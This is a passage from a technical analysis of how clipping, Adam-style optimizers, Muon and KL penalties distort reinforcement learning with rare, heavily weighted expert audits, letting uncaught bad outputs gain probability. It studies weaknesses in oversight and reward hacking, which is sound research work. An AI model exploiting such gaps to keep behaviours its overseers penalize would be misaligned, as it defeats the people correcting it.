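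With larger steps, the uncaught bad outputs can undo a correction. In a batch with one caught bad output, with the batch mean subtracted and a learning rate of 1, the first step moves θ from 0 to −1.31. This leaves the bad outputs with a ratio of 0.42 and the good ones with 1.58. Clipping then removes the contributions of the caught output, which has a negative advantage and a low ratio, and of the good outputs, which have positive advantages and high ratios. The 31 uncaught bad outputs have positive advantages and low ratios, so they still contribute and push the probability of bad outputs back up.

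The second step therefore pushes only towards the bad output and brings θ back to −0.73. A third step brings θ to +0.05, where all ratios are close to 1 again, so a fourth takes it to −1.27. The size of the correction depends on how many steps the trainer happens to take.

### Penalties after the policy has moved

Many trainers use each output only once but split the batch into several parts and make one update for each. By the time an output in the third part is used, the first two updates have already changed the probability ratios of its tokens. The output's own audit did not affect those ratios, but it does determine the sign of the advantage. When a token's ratio is outside the clipping range, that sign determines whether the token contributes to the gradient.

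The mean reward in the running example is −0.5, so a bad output has an advantage of +1.5 if uncaught and −198.5 if caught. The table gives the average advantage that remains after clipping, before it is multiplied by ρ.

| Ratio of a token in a bad output | Full audit | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 0 | +1.49 |
| From 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Above 1.2 | −0.5 | −1.99 |

If training has already made the token less likely, clipping blocks the rare penalty but not the frequent reward. It does the reverse if training has made the token more likely. Random audits with clipping therefore pull the token back towards its old probability, even when a full audit would have left its probability unchanged.

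*All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) identifies another problem with how the rule handles a negative advantage and a high ratio. The rule caps the ratio at 1.2 when the advantage is positive, but it multiplies a negative advantage by the ratio without limit. At a ratio of 5, the penalty of −198.5 becomes −992.5.

Ratios outside the clipping range are most likely for rare tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is a much larger change in probability, but its ratio of 0.808 is still inside the range.

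This matters especially for audits that mostly deliver penalties. When an audit catches an output, GRPO also penalizes the output's harmless tokens, most heavily those whose probability has just risen. However, multiplying by the ratio corrects for sampling from the old policy. Capping the ratio makes updates steadier but adds its own bias.

### Variants of the rule

The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the advantage, for penalties and rewards at different ratios.

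| Rule | Penalty, ratio 0.5 | Penalty, ratio 5 | Reward, ratio 0.5 | Reward, ratio 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, 0.8 to 1.28 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Dual clipping, limit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All-quadrant, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-preserving, 0.8 to 1.28 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

*DAPO* raised only the upper edge of the clipping range, so that rare but useful tokens could gain probability faster. The upper edge applies only to positive advantages. With random audits, the change therefore lets a bad output gain more probability per batch when the audit misses it, but doesn't let it lose more when the audit catches it. In the example where each batch moves the policy to the edge, the change raises the average probability of the bad output from 0.545 to 0.574.

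Dual clipping adds a limit on the ratio for negative advantages, usually 3. Beyond the limit the objective is constant, so a token gets no penalty rather than one capped at three times the advantage. An expert's correction therefore has no effect on the tokens whose probability has risen most.

Liu and Chen apply the range to both signs of the advantage. They trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and compared average accuracy over 64 attempts per problem. With their rule, the smaller model reached 20.7%, against 17.5% with GRPO, and the larger one reached 38.3%, against about 34.5%. The rule also did better than dual clipping with a limit of 3. It has an advantage for random audits, which Liu and Chen don't discuss, because a token outside the range contributes nothing whether or not an expert caught the output. At given ratios, the average over random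 audits therefore matches a full audit under the same rule. But neither rewards nor penalties can pull such a token back into the range.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced gradient-preserving clipping in *Klear-Reasoner*. It keeps a limited gradient where the standard rule has none. They argue that the standard rule slows learning from bad outputs, because the model has to repeat similar failures before it can correct them. Their rule multiplies a penalty by 0.8 when the ratio is below 0.8.

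This bounds the gradient for a given advantage, but it does not limit how far the ratio can move. In the four-step example, an advantage of −100 would take the ratio to 0.19, lower than the 0.31 it would reach without clipping, because the fixed factor of 0.8 exceeds the true ratio. Random audits would at least give the right sign, but for a token at a ratio of 0.5, the average push is −0.85, compared with −0.4 under a full audit.

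Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of how much probability an update has moved. The new test lifts the restriction on rare tokens but still limits how far a large penalty can lower a common token's probability. On competition mathematics, a model with 30 billion parameters learned faster and more stably with this method than with GRPO.

### When sampling and training software disagree

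Ratios can differ from 1 before any learning has happened. Many systems generate outputs with fast serving software and compute gradients with separate training software. Both load the same parameters but round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If the trainer takes the denominator of ρ from the serving software, this difference enters the ratio.

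Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured the effect on a model with 7 billion parameters, using the first token of its answers to 500 questions. They compared several number formats with a 32-bit reference:

| Format used for sampling | Ratio off by more than 0.05 | Ratio off by more than 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, FP16 | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 16-bit, BF16 | 11.5% | 0.2% |
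| 8-bit weights (simulated) | 34.7% | 10.7% |

They conclude that with 8-bit weights, PPO would clip about one token in ten on its first step. The real share should be smaller, because clipping removes a token's gradient only when the ratio is too high and the advantage is positive, or the ratio is too low and the advantage is negative. If high and low ratios were equally common for both signs of the advantage, the share would be about one in twenty.

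Random audits bias the updates to these tokens from the first step. If a token in a bad output starts with a ratio of 0.75, the first update pushes its probability up on average, as the table of penalties above shows.

The trainer can avoid this by recomputing the old probabilities with the training software, which brings the first ratio back to 1. But the samples still come from a slightly different policy. Wu and Xu measured a simplified gradient and found that ignoring this difference causes an error of about 3% with BF16 and 11% with 8-bit weights. They did not run any training, and the error may differ for longer outputs.

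### Training on random rewards

If a reward is unrelated to the output, its advantage averages zero, and so does the gradient before clipping. Clipping can make the average gradient nonzero. Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the probability ratio is below 0.8, only the positive advantage contributes a gradient, so the average update raises the output's probability. Above 1.2, only the negative advantage contributes, and the average update lowers it.

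The upper and lower clipping limits do not balance for common tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 can fall below the lower limit of 0.68, but it cannot exceed the upper limit of 1.02 because probabilities cannot be greater than 1. Clipping can therefore only push its probability up. A model that already solves many problems in a useful way could get better just by doing so more often.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, and rewarded each answer with probability 0.5 regardless of its content. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Accuracy also rose, at a different speed, when the probability was only one in a thousand. When no answer was rewarded, the model didn't change because all gradients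 were zero.

The model often reasoned by writing Python code that it could not run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this tendency, mostly failed to improve. The first version of the paper left the mechanism unresolved, but Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping in a February 2026 revision.

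Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the training on the same model and found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often rose with clipping switched off and sometimes fell with it on. They also calculated that the correction from upper clipping is at most about a seventeenth the size of the unclipped term.

The runs without clipping are stronger evidence than the calculation, which compares typical sizes. Under random rewards the unclipped term averages zero, so a much smaller term with a consistent sign could still determine the direction of training. Chen and colleagues agree that clipping systematically makes the policy less varied, but they deny that this explains the gains.

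They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model, because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. They measure damage as how much of the push towards correct answers is lost when random rewards replace true ones. By their formulas, random rewards always remove all of this push on average. The push is smaller for an accurate model, so it loses less, but this does not explain why random rewards would improve it.

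A third explanation is that the model saw the test problems during pretraining, and that even training with random rewards brings back memorized solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) takes this view and also reports tests of rewards that were random, inverted or based on the model's own most common wrong answer.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, which memorized test answers cannot explain. They took two versions of an OLMo model, saved shortly before and after it began training on more specialized data, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier version gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later version, the later version gained 13.7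 points and the earlier version gained 2.9. Answer quality cannot be the whole explanation, because both versions trained on the same answers.

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. In the group with the 4.5-point gain, one run went from 13.5% to 80%, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards in that group mostly moved the policy in unpredictable directions, one of which happened to be very good. The 13.7-point gain is harder to attribute to a single lucky run.

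Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and consider the explanation unsettled. The experiments matter for random audits whichever explanation is right, because most batches in the running example contain no expert correction, and the policy can change a great deal in response to rewards that carry no information about what experts want. A model may also improve on a benchmark during audited training without learning anything from the audits.

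### Whether training needs the ratio

The ratio multiplies the advantage, to correct for sampling from the old policy, and determines which tokens clipping drops from the gradient. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed each function separately while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, with two updates per batch. Training was about as stable as ordinary GRPO without the multiplication, but became unstable without clipping.

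In *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also set the multiplier to 1 and got similar final accuracy with smoother training. They then invert the ratio for positive advantages, so tokens whose probability has fallen get a stronger push upward. This could be harmful with random audits. If a correction has halved the probability of a token in a bad output, uncaught bad outputs would push that probability back up with a factor of 2 instead of 0.5, before any limit on extreme ratios is applied.

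Dropping the multiplier is harmless only while the policy stays close to the one that produced the samples, and it may no longer be close when expert labels arrive late. Clipping is harder to drop. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, randomly flipped rewards lowered performance by up to 30.7 points in training without clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Zhang and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO stayed stable without clipping for 300 steps, which they attribute to its smaller updates. Its updates would no longer be small with scaled audits, because it would apply a correction of −198 without scaling it down.

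If a trainer takes only one update per batch and computes the old probabilities with the training software, every ratio equals 1. Clipping then has no effect, so it cannot distort the audits, but it also provides no protection. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with one update per batch improved at first and later collapsed.

Their alternative ignores the ratio and drops any output whose average token probability under the current policy is above about 0.86. It stayed stable with one update per batch. With several updates, it matched GRPO's accuracy on mathematics and cut training time by about 18%, because it doesn't need probabilities from the old policy.

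This test does not depend on whether an expert has caught an output, so the average over audits stays correct for the outputs that remain. But the test removes the outputs that the model produces most confidently. If a trick becomes so habitual that its average token probability exceeds the threshold, training can no longer penalize it.

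## Gradient norm clipping and the Adam optimizer

Gradient norm clipping and the optimizer, usually Adam, are the last steps before the parameters change. Both respond to the length of the batch gradient. When audits are rare, the unusually long gradients are the ones that contain expert corrections.

### What clipping does to a rare correction

Gradient norm clipping replaces the batch gradient g with

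clip(g) = min(1, τ/‖g‖) · g

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and τ is a threshold. A gradient shorter than τ passes unchanged, and a longer one keeps its direction but shrinks to length τ. The thresholds are often round numbers. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, quote a threshold of 1 for the pretraining of both GPT-3 and Llama 2.

Suppose a batch consists of 64 bad outputs from the running example, all with the same ∇ log π of length 1, and that the code subtracts no baseline. The batch gradient then equals the average recorded reward times that shared direction. Under a full audit it is −1, which a threshold of 1 leaves alone. Under random audits with p = 0.01, each audit lowers the average by 200/64 = 3.125:

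| Audits in the batch | Chance | Batch gradient | After clipping at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.526 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.340 | −2.125 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.108 | −5.25 | −1 |
| 3 or more | 0.027 | −8.375 or lower | −1 |

The average before clipping is −1, as it should be. After clipping it is

0.526 × 1 + 0.474 × (−1) = +0.05

so training drifts slightly towards the bad output. Clipping has turned the size of the correction into a vote, in which each batch counts once, and 53% of batches contain no audit.

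A higher threshold fixes this. The average is −0.42 with a threshold of 2, −0.87 with 5 and −0.99 with 10. A larger batch also helps. With 640 bad outputs and a threshold of 1, the average is about −0.68. The threshold has to grow as audits become rarer, because one audit shifts the average of n outputs by 2/(pn). At p = 0.001 and a batch of 64, a threshold of 1 gives an average of +0.88, and even a batch with a single audit is clipped unless the threshold is above 30.

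The effect of clipping depends on the threshold relative to the length of an ordinary gradient. In the earlier one-parameter example, where half the outputs are bad, a batch with no caught bad output has a gradient of +0.25. Clipping at 1 changes the average gradient from −0.25 to −0.09, which is too small but has the right sign. With a threshold below about 0.66, the average has the wrong sign. Below 0.25, the code clips every batch's gradient, preserving only its direction.

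Clipping also shortens the entire gradient vector, including the parts unrelated to the audited output. If corrections make a batch gradient five times as long as the threshold, every unrelated prompt in that batch contributes a fifth as much as it would without clipping.

Some training code clips each example's gradient before averaging, as do methods for protecting the privacy of training data. In the example, this has the same effect as capping rewards at ±1, and a larger batch does not help.

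### A bias that smaller steps do not remove

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) worked out in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* how large this error can be in general. If every gradient is exact, clipping only slows training, because a clipped gradient still points in the same direction and gradients near a minimum are too short to clip. If gradients are noisy, a single gradient can be long even where the true gradient is zero. The average clipped gradient is then generally not zero at the minimum, so training moves to a point where that average is zero.

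Their result depends on σ, the standard deviation of the gradient noise. For thresholds up to 2σ, they construct problems in which clipped training can only settle where the true gradient is at least σ/12. For higher thresholds the corresponding figure is σ²/(6τ). They also prove that clipped gradient descent always gets within a distance of this order, so the remaining error is

min(σ, σ²/τ)

up to a constant factor. Lowering the learning rate or training for longer shrinks the other terms in their bound but not this one.

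The problem in their proof closely resembles random audits. A parameter x has the gradient x + a with a small probability p, and x otherwise. The average gradient is x + pa, so the true minimum is at −pa. With p = 0.01 and a = 100, the minimum is at −1. If the code clips the rare gradient to τ, training settles where pτ + (1 − p)x = 0, which is x = −0.10 for τ = 10 and x = −0.51 for τ = 50. Training reaches the true minimum only if τ is at least 99, because the rare gradient is 99 at that point.

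Koloskova and colleagues point out an exception: if the noise is bounded, a clipping threshold above that bound removes the bias. Audit noise is bounded if the corrections and the individual gradients are. But the threshold must then be as large as the norm of a gradient that contains a full correction, so the bias disappears only when clipping no longer shrinks the corrections.

For the batch of 64 bad outputs, the variance of the batch gradient is 396/64 ≈ 6.2, so σ is about 2.5. A threshold of 1 is therefore well within the range where the error can be as large as the noise.

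### When long gradients are mostly noise

A separate line of research recommends clipping because of rare, very large gradients. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, measured the gradient noise of two networks. For an image classifier, the noise stayed close to its typical size. For the language model BERT, some gradients were far longer than average, and the estimated variance had not settled even after nearly ten million samples. They call noise heavy-tailed if its variance may be infinite, and assume only that

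E[‖noise‖^α] ≤ σ^α

for some α between 1 and 2. An α of exactly 2 is the usual assumption of finite variance.

When gradient noise has infinite variance, plain gradient descent can fail to converge. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues show that for the simple loss x²/2, the expected squared gradient is infinite after any update with a step size fixed in advance, because a single enormous sample can move the parameter arbitrarily far. They prove that training converges with clipping, and that no other method can converge at a faster rate in general.

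This does not contradict the bias result, because Koloskova and colleagues keep the threshold fixed, whereas in the convergence proof it grows with the number of training steps. A higher threshold shrinks the term σ²/τ. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) explain in *High Probability Convergence of Clipped-SGD Under Heavy-tailed Noise* that a lower threshold reduces the variance of the clipped gradient but increases its bias. They prove that, with suitable thresholds and step sizes, a single run converges with high probability, not just that runs converge on average.

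In *From Gradient Clipping to Normalization for Heavy Tailed SGD*, however, Hübler, Fatkhullin and He (2024) note that trainers in practice typically use small constant thresholds. In their language-modelling experiments, the fraction of gradients clipped rose during training until it reached 100%. Training was then equivalent to normalized gradient descent, which gives every step the same length. They prove that normalized descent also converges when the gradient noise has infinite variance, provided that large batches or momentum (a running average of past gradients) first average the noise. Without either, it stops short of convergence by an amount that depends on the noise.

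Momentum can help with audits only if the code averages the raw gradients before normalizing them. In the example with 64 bad outputs, averaging the raw batch gradients with a decay of 0.9 lowers the standard deviation from 2.5 to 0.57 around the mean of −1, so the direction after normalizing is usually right. The usual training loop clips first and applies momentum later, so it averages gradients that clipping has already distorted and gets +0.05, which has the wrong sign.

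Random audits at a fixed p have finite variance, so they are not a case in which plain gradient descent must fail. Hübler and colleagues note that plain gradient descent is as efficient as possible under finite variance if the trainer chooses the step size well. But the variance of a correction roughly doubles each time the trainer halves p. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold also when the variance is finite but impractically large, and the variance from auditing at a rate of one in ten thousand might well be that large.

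Gorbunov, Danilova and Gasnikov (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise via Accelerated Gradient Clipping*, study the case closest to audits, where the noise has finite variance but extreme values are not guaranteed to be very unlikely. They ran plain gradient descent on the same problem with three noise distributions of equal variance. The standard guarantees for the average result were identical, but single runs swung much more widely around the solution when extreme values were more common. Clipping reduced these swings. A developer may train a large model only once or twice, so a method that is right on average over many runs may not help much.

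Clipping does not change the direction of the average gradient if the noise is symmetric around the true gradient, but audit noise is highly asymmetric. On a bad output, the deviation is +2 in 99% of cases and −198 in the other 1%. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues motivate clipping by saying that one gradient "could be very large and incorrect". With audits, the very large gradient is the only one that contains the expert's verdict, and the small ones all point in the wrong direction.

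*From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (Sadiev, 2026) develops "shifted" clipping to avoid moving the solution in problems with extra constraints or with data spread over many machines. In these problems, plain clipping can move the solution even if the gradients contain no noise. Audit bias comes from the noise, so it would need a different remedy.

### How Adam responds to a spike

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter. With g as the parameter's current gradient, it computes

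m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ + α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant and the plus sign applies when the trainer maximizes reward. (Here v is Adam's second average, not the expert's verdict.) Standard implementations also correct both averages for having started at zero. The first average is momentum. The second tracks the typical squared gradient, and dividing by its root gives parameters with small and large gradients steps of similar size.

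Suppose that a parameter's gradient is H in one update and zero in all others. After k more updates, m is (1 − β₁)β₁ᵏH and v is (1 − β₂)β₂ᵏH². Leaving out ε, the step is

α · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · (β₁/√β₂)ᵏ

for positive H, and minus this for negative H. The height of the spike has cancelled. With the common β₁ of 0.9, the steps add up to 5.8 learning rates for β₂ = 0.95 and 31.8 for β₂ = 0.999. Doubling the penalty, or multiplying it by a thousand, changes nothing.

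An ordinary gradient that stays constant moves the parameter by one full learning rate per update. In 99 updates without an audit, the parameter would therefore move 99 learning rates towards the bad output, and no single spike could reverse that. But Adam's second average, v, reduces the imbalance, because the spike raises v and so shrinks the ordinary steps that follow. With an ordinary gradient of +1, a spike of −199 and β₂ = 0.95, ordinary steps become 45 times smaller right after the spike and recover to half their normal size within about 130 updates. With β₂ = 0.999, they become only 6 times smaller but take about 2,600 updates to recover to half.

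Whether training moves the parameter in the right direction therefore depends on how the number of updates between corrections compares with the number that v averages over. v averages over roughly 1/(1 − β₂) updates, which is 20 for β₂ = 0.95 and 1,000 for β₂ = 0.999. The table shows how far the parameter moves per 100 updates, in multiples of the learning rate, once the averages have settled. Positive numbers mean movement towards the bad output. The table assumes that each update uses one bad output with a constant ∇ log π, that experts audit exactly every Tth output, and that the scaled reward makes the average gradient −1.

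| Updates between audits (T) | Spike | Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −39 | −9.9 | −11.4 |
| 100 | −199 | +4.4 | −4.8 |
| 1,000 | −1,999 | +78 | −0.9 |

Under a full audit, both versions would move by −100. With β₂ = 0.95, the direction flips when audits are more than about 66 updates apart. The version with the longer memory moves in the right direction in all three rows, but at most a ninth as far as it would under a full audit, because the spikes inflate the divisor.

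With batches of 64 and p = 0.01, experts catch a bad output about every 4 updates if half of all outputs are bad, every 32 updates if 5% are, and every 157 updates if 1% are. The reversal may therefore occur for a rare trick but not for a common one. In a real network, many other prompts also contribute gradients to each parameter. If those gradients dominate v, an audit hardly changes the divisor, and Adam's update is almost linear in the correction.

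Clipping before Adam makes matters worse in one respect, because Adam undoes the slowdown that a low threshold would otherwise cause. If the threshold is so low that the code clips every batch, all gradients have the same length, and v adjusts to that length. Adam then restores full-sized steps, which in the one-parameter example still average 0.45 towards the bad output, as calculated earlier.

### The counterexample of Reddi, Kale and Kumar

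The general problem has been known since 2018, when *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar) identified an error in the original proof that Adam converges. The paper reports that in some applications, a few batches produce large, informative gradients whose influence fades too quickly. Its example reduces this to one parameter x between −1 and 1, trained to minimize a loss whose slope is C (greater than 2) in every third update and −1 in the other two. Over three updates the slopes add up to C − 2, which is positive, so the total loss is lowest at x = −1.

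They set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3 this gives β₂ = 0.1, and the second average settles into a cycle of 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07. The three steps, in learning rates, are

−3/√8.21 = −1.05

+1/√1.72 = +0.76

+1/√1.07 = +0.97

Adam's steps add up to +0.68, so x moves up until it reaches +1, the worst point available. Plain gradient descent would move by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 and reach the best point. Adam divides the large gradient by a v that already includes it, but that gradient's contribution to v has mostly decayed by the time the small gradients arrive.

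A β₂ of 0.1 is far lower than the values used in practice, and with β₂ = 0.999 the same sequence would end at −1. But Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, there is another problem on which Adam fails. The large gradient in those problems is rarer and larger than in this example. They also prove a version in which the large gradient arrives at random times, as with random audits.

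Heilman and Mohanty show that Adam can fail even when the large gradient is not rare. With slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, it fails at every β₁ and β₂ if δ is small enough. Their proof also covers several relatives of Adam, and for Adam itself the order of the slopes can be random. This version matters only modestly in practice. For β₂ = 0.95 and no momentum, δ has to be below about 0.04, so the two directions nearly balance and finishing at the wrong end does little harm. Audits are closer to the original version, since the expert's corrections outweigh the routine rewards two to one and lose only because they are rare.

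Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the largest v so far, so the divisor never shrinks between corrections. With audits every 100 updates and β₂ = 0.95, the parameter in the table would eventually move −2.2 learning rates per 100 updates instead of +4.4. This is the right direction, but at about 1/45 of the speed under a full audit. Adam has remained more widely used, according to Heilman and Mohanty.

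### The reply: fix the problem first

In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked why Adam works so well in practice if common settings fall within the range of the counterexample. Their answer is that Reddi and colleagues pick β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge with those values, whereas practitioners tune the settings for a problem they already have.

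For a fixed problem, they prove that Adam converges if β₂ exceeds a threshold that depends on the problem and β₁ is below √β₂. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity. They tested 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂. On two image-recognition tasks, the error with low values of both was about 1.4 times the error with a high β₂, while on a function built to expose this divergence it was 70 times as large.

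In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, a longer version of the work, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the threshold for β₂ rises as batches get smaller. They advise trainers to raise β₂ when Adam works poorly, and to raise it more for small batches.

For random audits, the reply's guarantee applies if the trainer chooses a high enough β₂ after fixing p and the batch size, as in the right-hand column of the table. A trainer who keeps β₂ at 0.95 while making audits ever rarer is fixing β₂ first, as in the counterexample. The guarantee also only brings Adam within some distance of a solution, and that distance grows with the noise. Adam reaches an exact solution only if every batch's gradient is zero wherever the average gradient is zero. Audits generally break this condition as long as the policy still produces outputs on which the expert and the cheap judge disagree.

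Short training runs complicate the advice. A reinforcement learning run may last only a few hundred updates, while β₂ = 0.999 averages squared gradients over about 1,000. With the usual correction for starting at zero, v is then close to a plain average over the run so far. When a rare trick is first caught, the divisor rises for the rest of the run, but every earlier update has already been applied in the wrong direction without that reduction in size.

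### Plain gradient descent in language-model training

Plain gradient descent, often called SGD, adds α times the gradient to the parameters. This update is linear in the rewards if the earlier steps were, so using SGD would remove one source of distortion. Trainers have long avoided SGD for language models because it does poorly in pretraining. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that SGD does badly with large batches but comes closer to Adam's performance as batches shrink.

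Reinforcement learning seems to be more forgiving. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and logic-style tasks, mostly with GRPO. The table gives the average score of the Qwen3 8B model on six reasoning benchmarks, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens:

| Optimizer | Momentum | Division by √v | Average score |
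|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 69.5 |
| SGD | no | no | 70.0 |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 67.3 |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 71.1 |

AdamW is Adam with a separate rule for shrinking the parameters. On programming problems with a smaller model, SGD beat AdamW by about eight points. In a longer run of 500 updates, SGD was 0.6 to 1.5 points behind AdamW, and the two optimizers were roughly level when trained with PPO.

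Mukherjee and colleagues offer two reasons. In reinforcement learning, the standard deviation of √v across parameters was 22 times lower than in supervised training, so dividing by √v did little that a single learning rate could not. Momentum was also unrelated to the current gradient in reinforcement learning, where each update changes the data, whereas in supervised training the two pointed in almost the same direction.

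These experiments show that Adam is not required, which matters if updates need to stay linear in the reward. But they did not test SGD with scaled audits. An automatic test scored every answer, and GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so no reward could dominate the way −199 does. SGD also needed a much larger learning rate than AdamW. With scaled audits, a single caught bad output would produce an update 199 times as large as an ordinary one, which could wreck the policy without clipping.

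Rounding may also add a small distortion. SGD changed fewer than 0.5% of the parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that many updates are too small to register at the precision used to store the parameters. If rounding discards ordinary updates but keeps the corrections, which are 199 times larger, the corrections get too much weight in the average. This effect would be the opposite of clipping's, and the result would be no closer to that of a full audit.

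### Muon and other optimizers that discard size

Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that has become popular in pretraining, discards more information about gradient size than Adam does. It treats each weight matrix as a unit. It averages past gradients into a momentum matrix, splits that matrix into independent directions, and gives every direction the same strength, so multiplying the momentum by a thousand would not change the step.

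For a single parameter, this means using only the sign of the momentum. With β₁ = 0.9 and the audits from the Adam table, the parameter moves by −50 learning rates per 100 updates when audits come every 20 updates, +42 when they come every 100, and +90 when they come every 1,000. At an interval of 100, the spike of −199 keeps the momentum negative for 29 updates, and the parameter moves the wrong way at full step size for the other 71. Sign-based steps have no second average to shrink them after a correction, so at this interval they do much worse than Adam with either memory. Heilman and Mohanty's three-slope counterexample also applies to Muon.

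In a full matrix, a correction would also share the step with every other direction, including those that contain mostly noise. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that attributes Muon's failures in training on right-or-wrong rewards to this equalizing of directions, and proposes suppressing the weak ones instead.

Their own experiments were more favourable to Muon. They trained models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on simulated household tasks, where the agent learns only at the end whether it succeeded. In the smallest model trained with GRPO, Muon raised the success rate late in training by 11 points over AdamW. But its updates were about 3.5 times as large, and the late advantage disappeared when Ruan and colleagues matched update sizes. In a 3-billion-parameter model, a better learning rate for AdamW nearly closed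 the gap in progress during training. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) also reports higher success rates, but it combines Muon with changes to sampling, importance correction and reward shaping, so the gain can't be attributed to Muon alone.

Rewards in these tasks were sparse in time, but every attempt received one, so the experiments provide little evidence about rewards that are missing for 99 attempts in 100 and enormous for the last. In the same experiments, AdamW lost nearly all of its success under one of the training objectives at five times the standard learning rate or more. This matters for audits because a trainer who sees that they have slowed Adam down might raise the learning rate to compensate. If v has a short memory, it falls back between corrections, and the higher rate would then apply in full to updates that contain no expert verdict.

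## KL penalties and adaptive KL controllers

PPO's ratio clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small moves can add up. A KL penalty limits the total distance from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

averaged over the current policy's outputs. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times this distance. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) shows why ratio clipping is no substitute. PPO kept successive policies close together even in runs that eventually over-optimized the reward once the researchers had relaxed the KL coefficient.

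### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract the penalty from the reward:

R = r − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The logarithm in the KL penalty is a sum over tokens, so PPO code can subtract each token's share of the penalty from that token's reward. Lambert explains that GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term.

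A fixed β is consistent with the expectation argument in either place, because the penalty on an output depends on its text and the two policies, not on whether an expert audited it. The average of R over audits is therefore v minus the penalty, as under a full audit.

The penalty also acts on every output. A batch of 64 contains 64 penalty terms but, at an audit probability of 1%, only 0.64 audits on average. Between audits the penalty is the only thing that holds the policy back from the cheap reward, and its strength depends on β. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, include a proof that the best policy for this objective is

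π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the reference policy produces the running example's bad output half the time. With β = 1, the best policy produces it 27% of the time under a full audit and 73% of the time with no audits. So a long stretch in which the bad output is never caught can raise its frequency to 73%, but no higher. With β = 0.04, that limit is practically 100%.

Useful KL coefficients tend to be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports poor results with coefficients of 0 and 2, and the best results with values around 0.01 to 0.02. Wang and colleagues used 0.005. In their runs without audits, true quality fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with β = 0.001, but by at most 0.007 with β = 0.01 or 0.05.

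### What normalization does to the penalty

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that the two placements are equivalent only if the advantage is linear in the reward. Dividing by a standard deviation violates this condition. The table uses the earlier group of four bad and four good outputs, with β = 0.04 and penalties too small to affect the standard deviation.

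| Group | Standard deviation | Weight of one unit of reward | Weight of the KL term, in the reward | Weight of the KL term, in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bad output caught | 0.53 | 1.87 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
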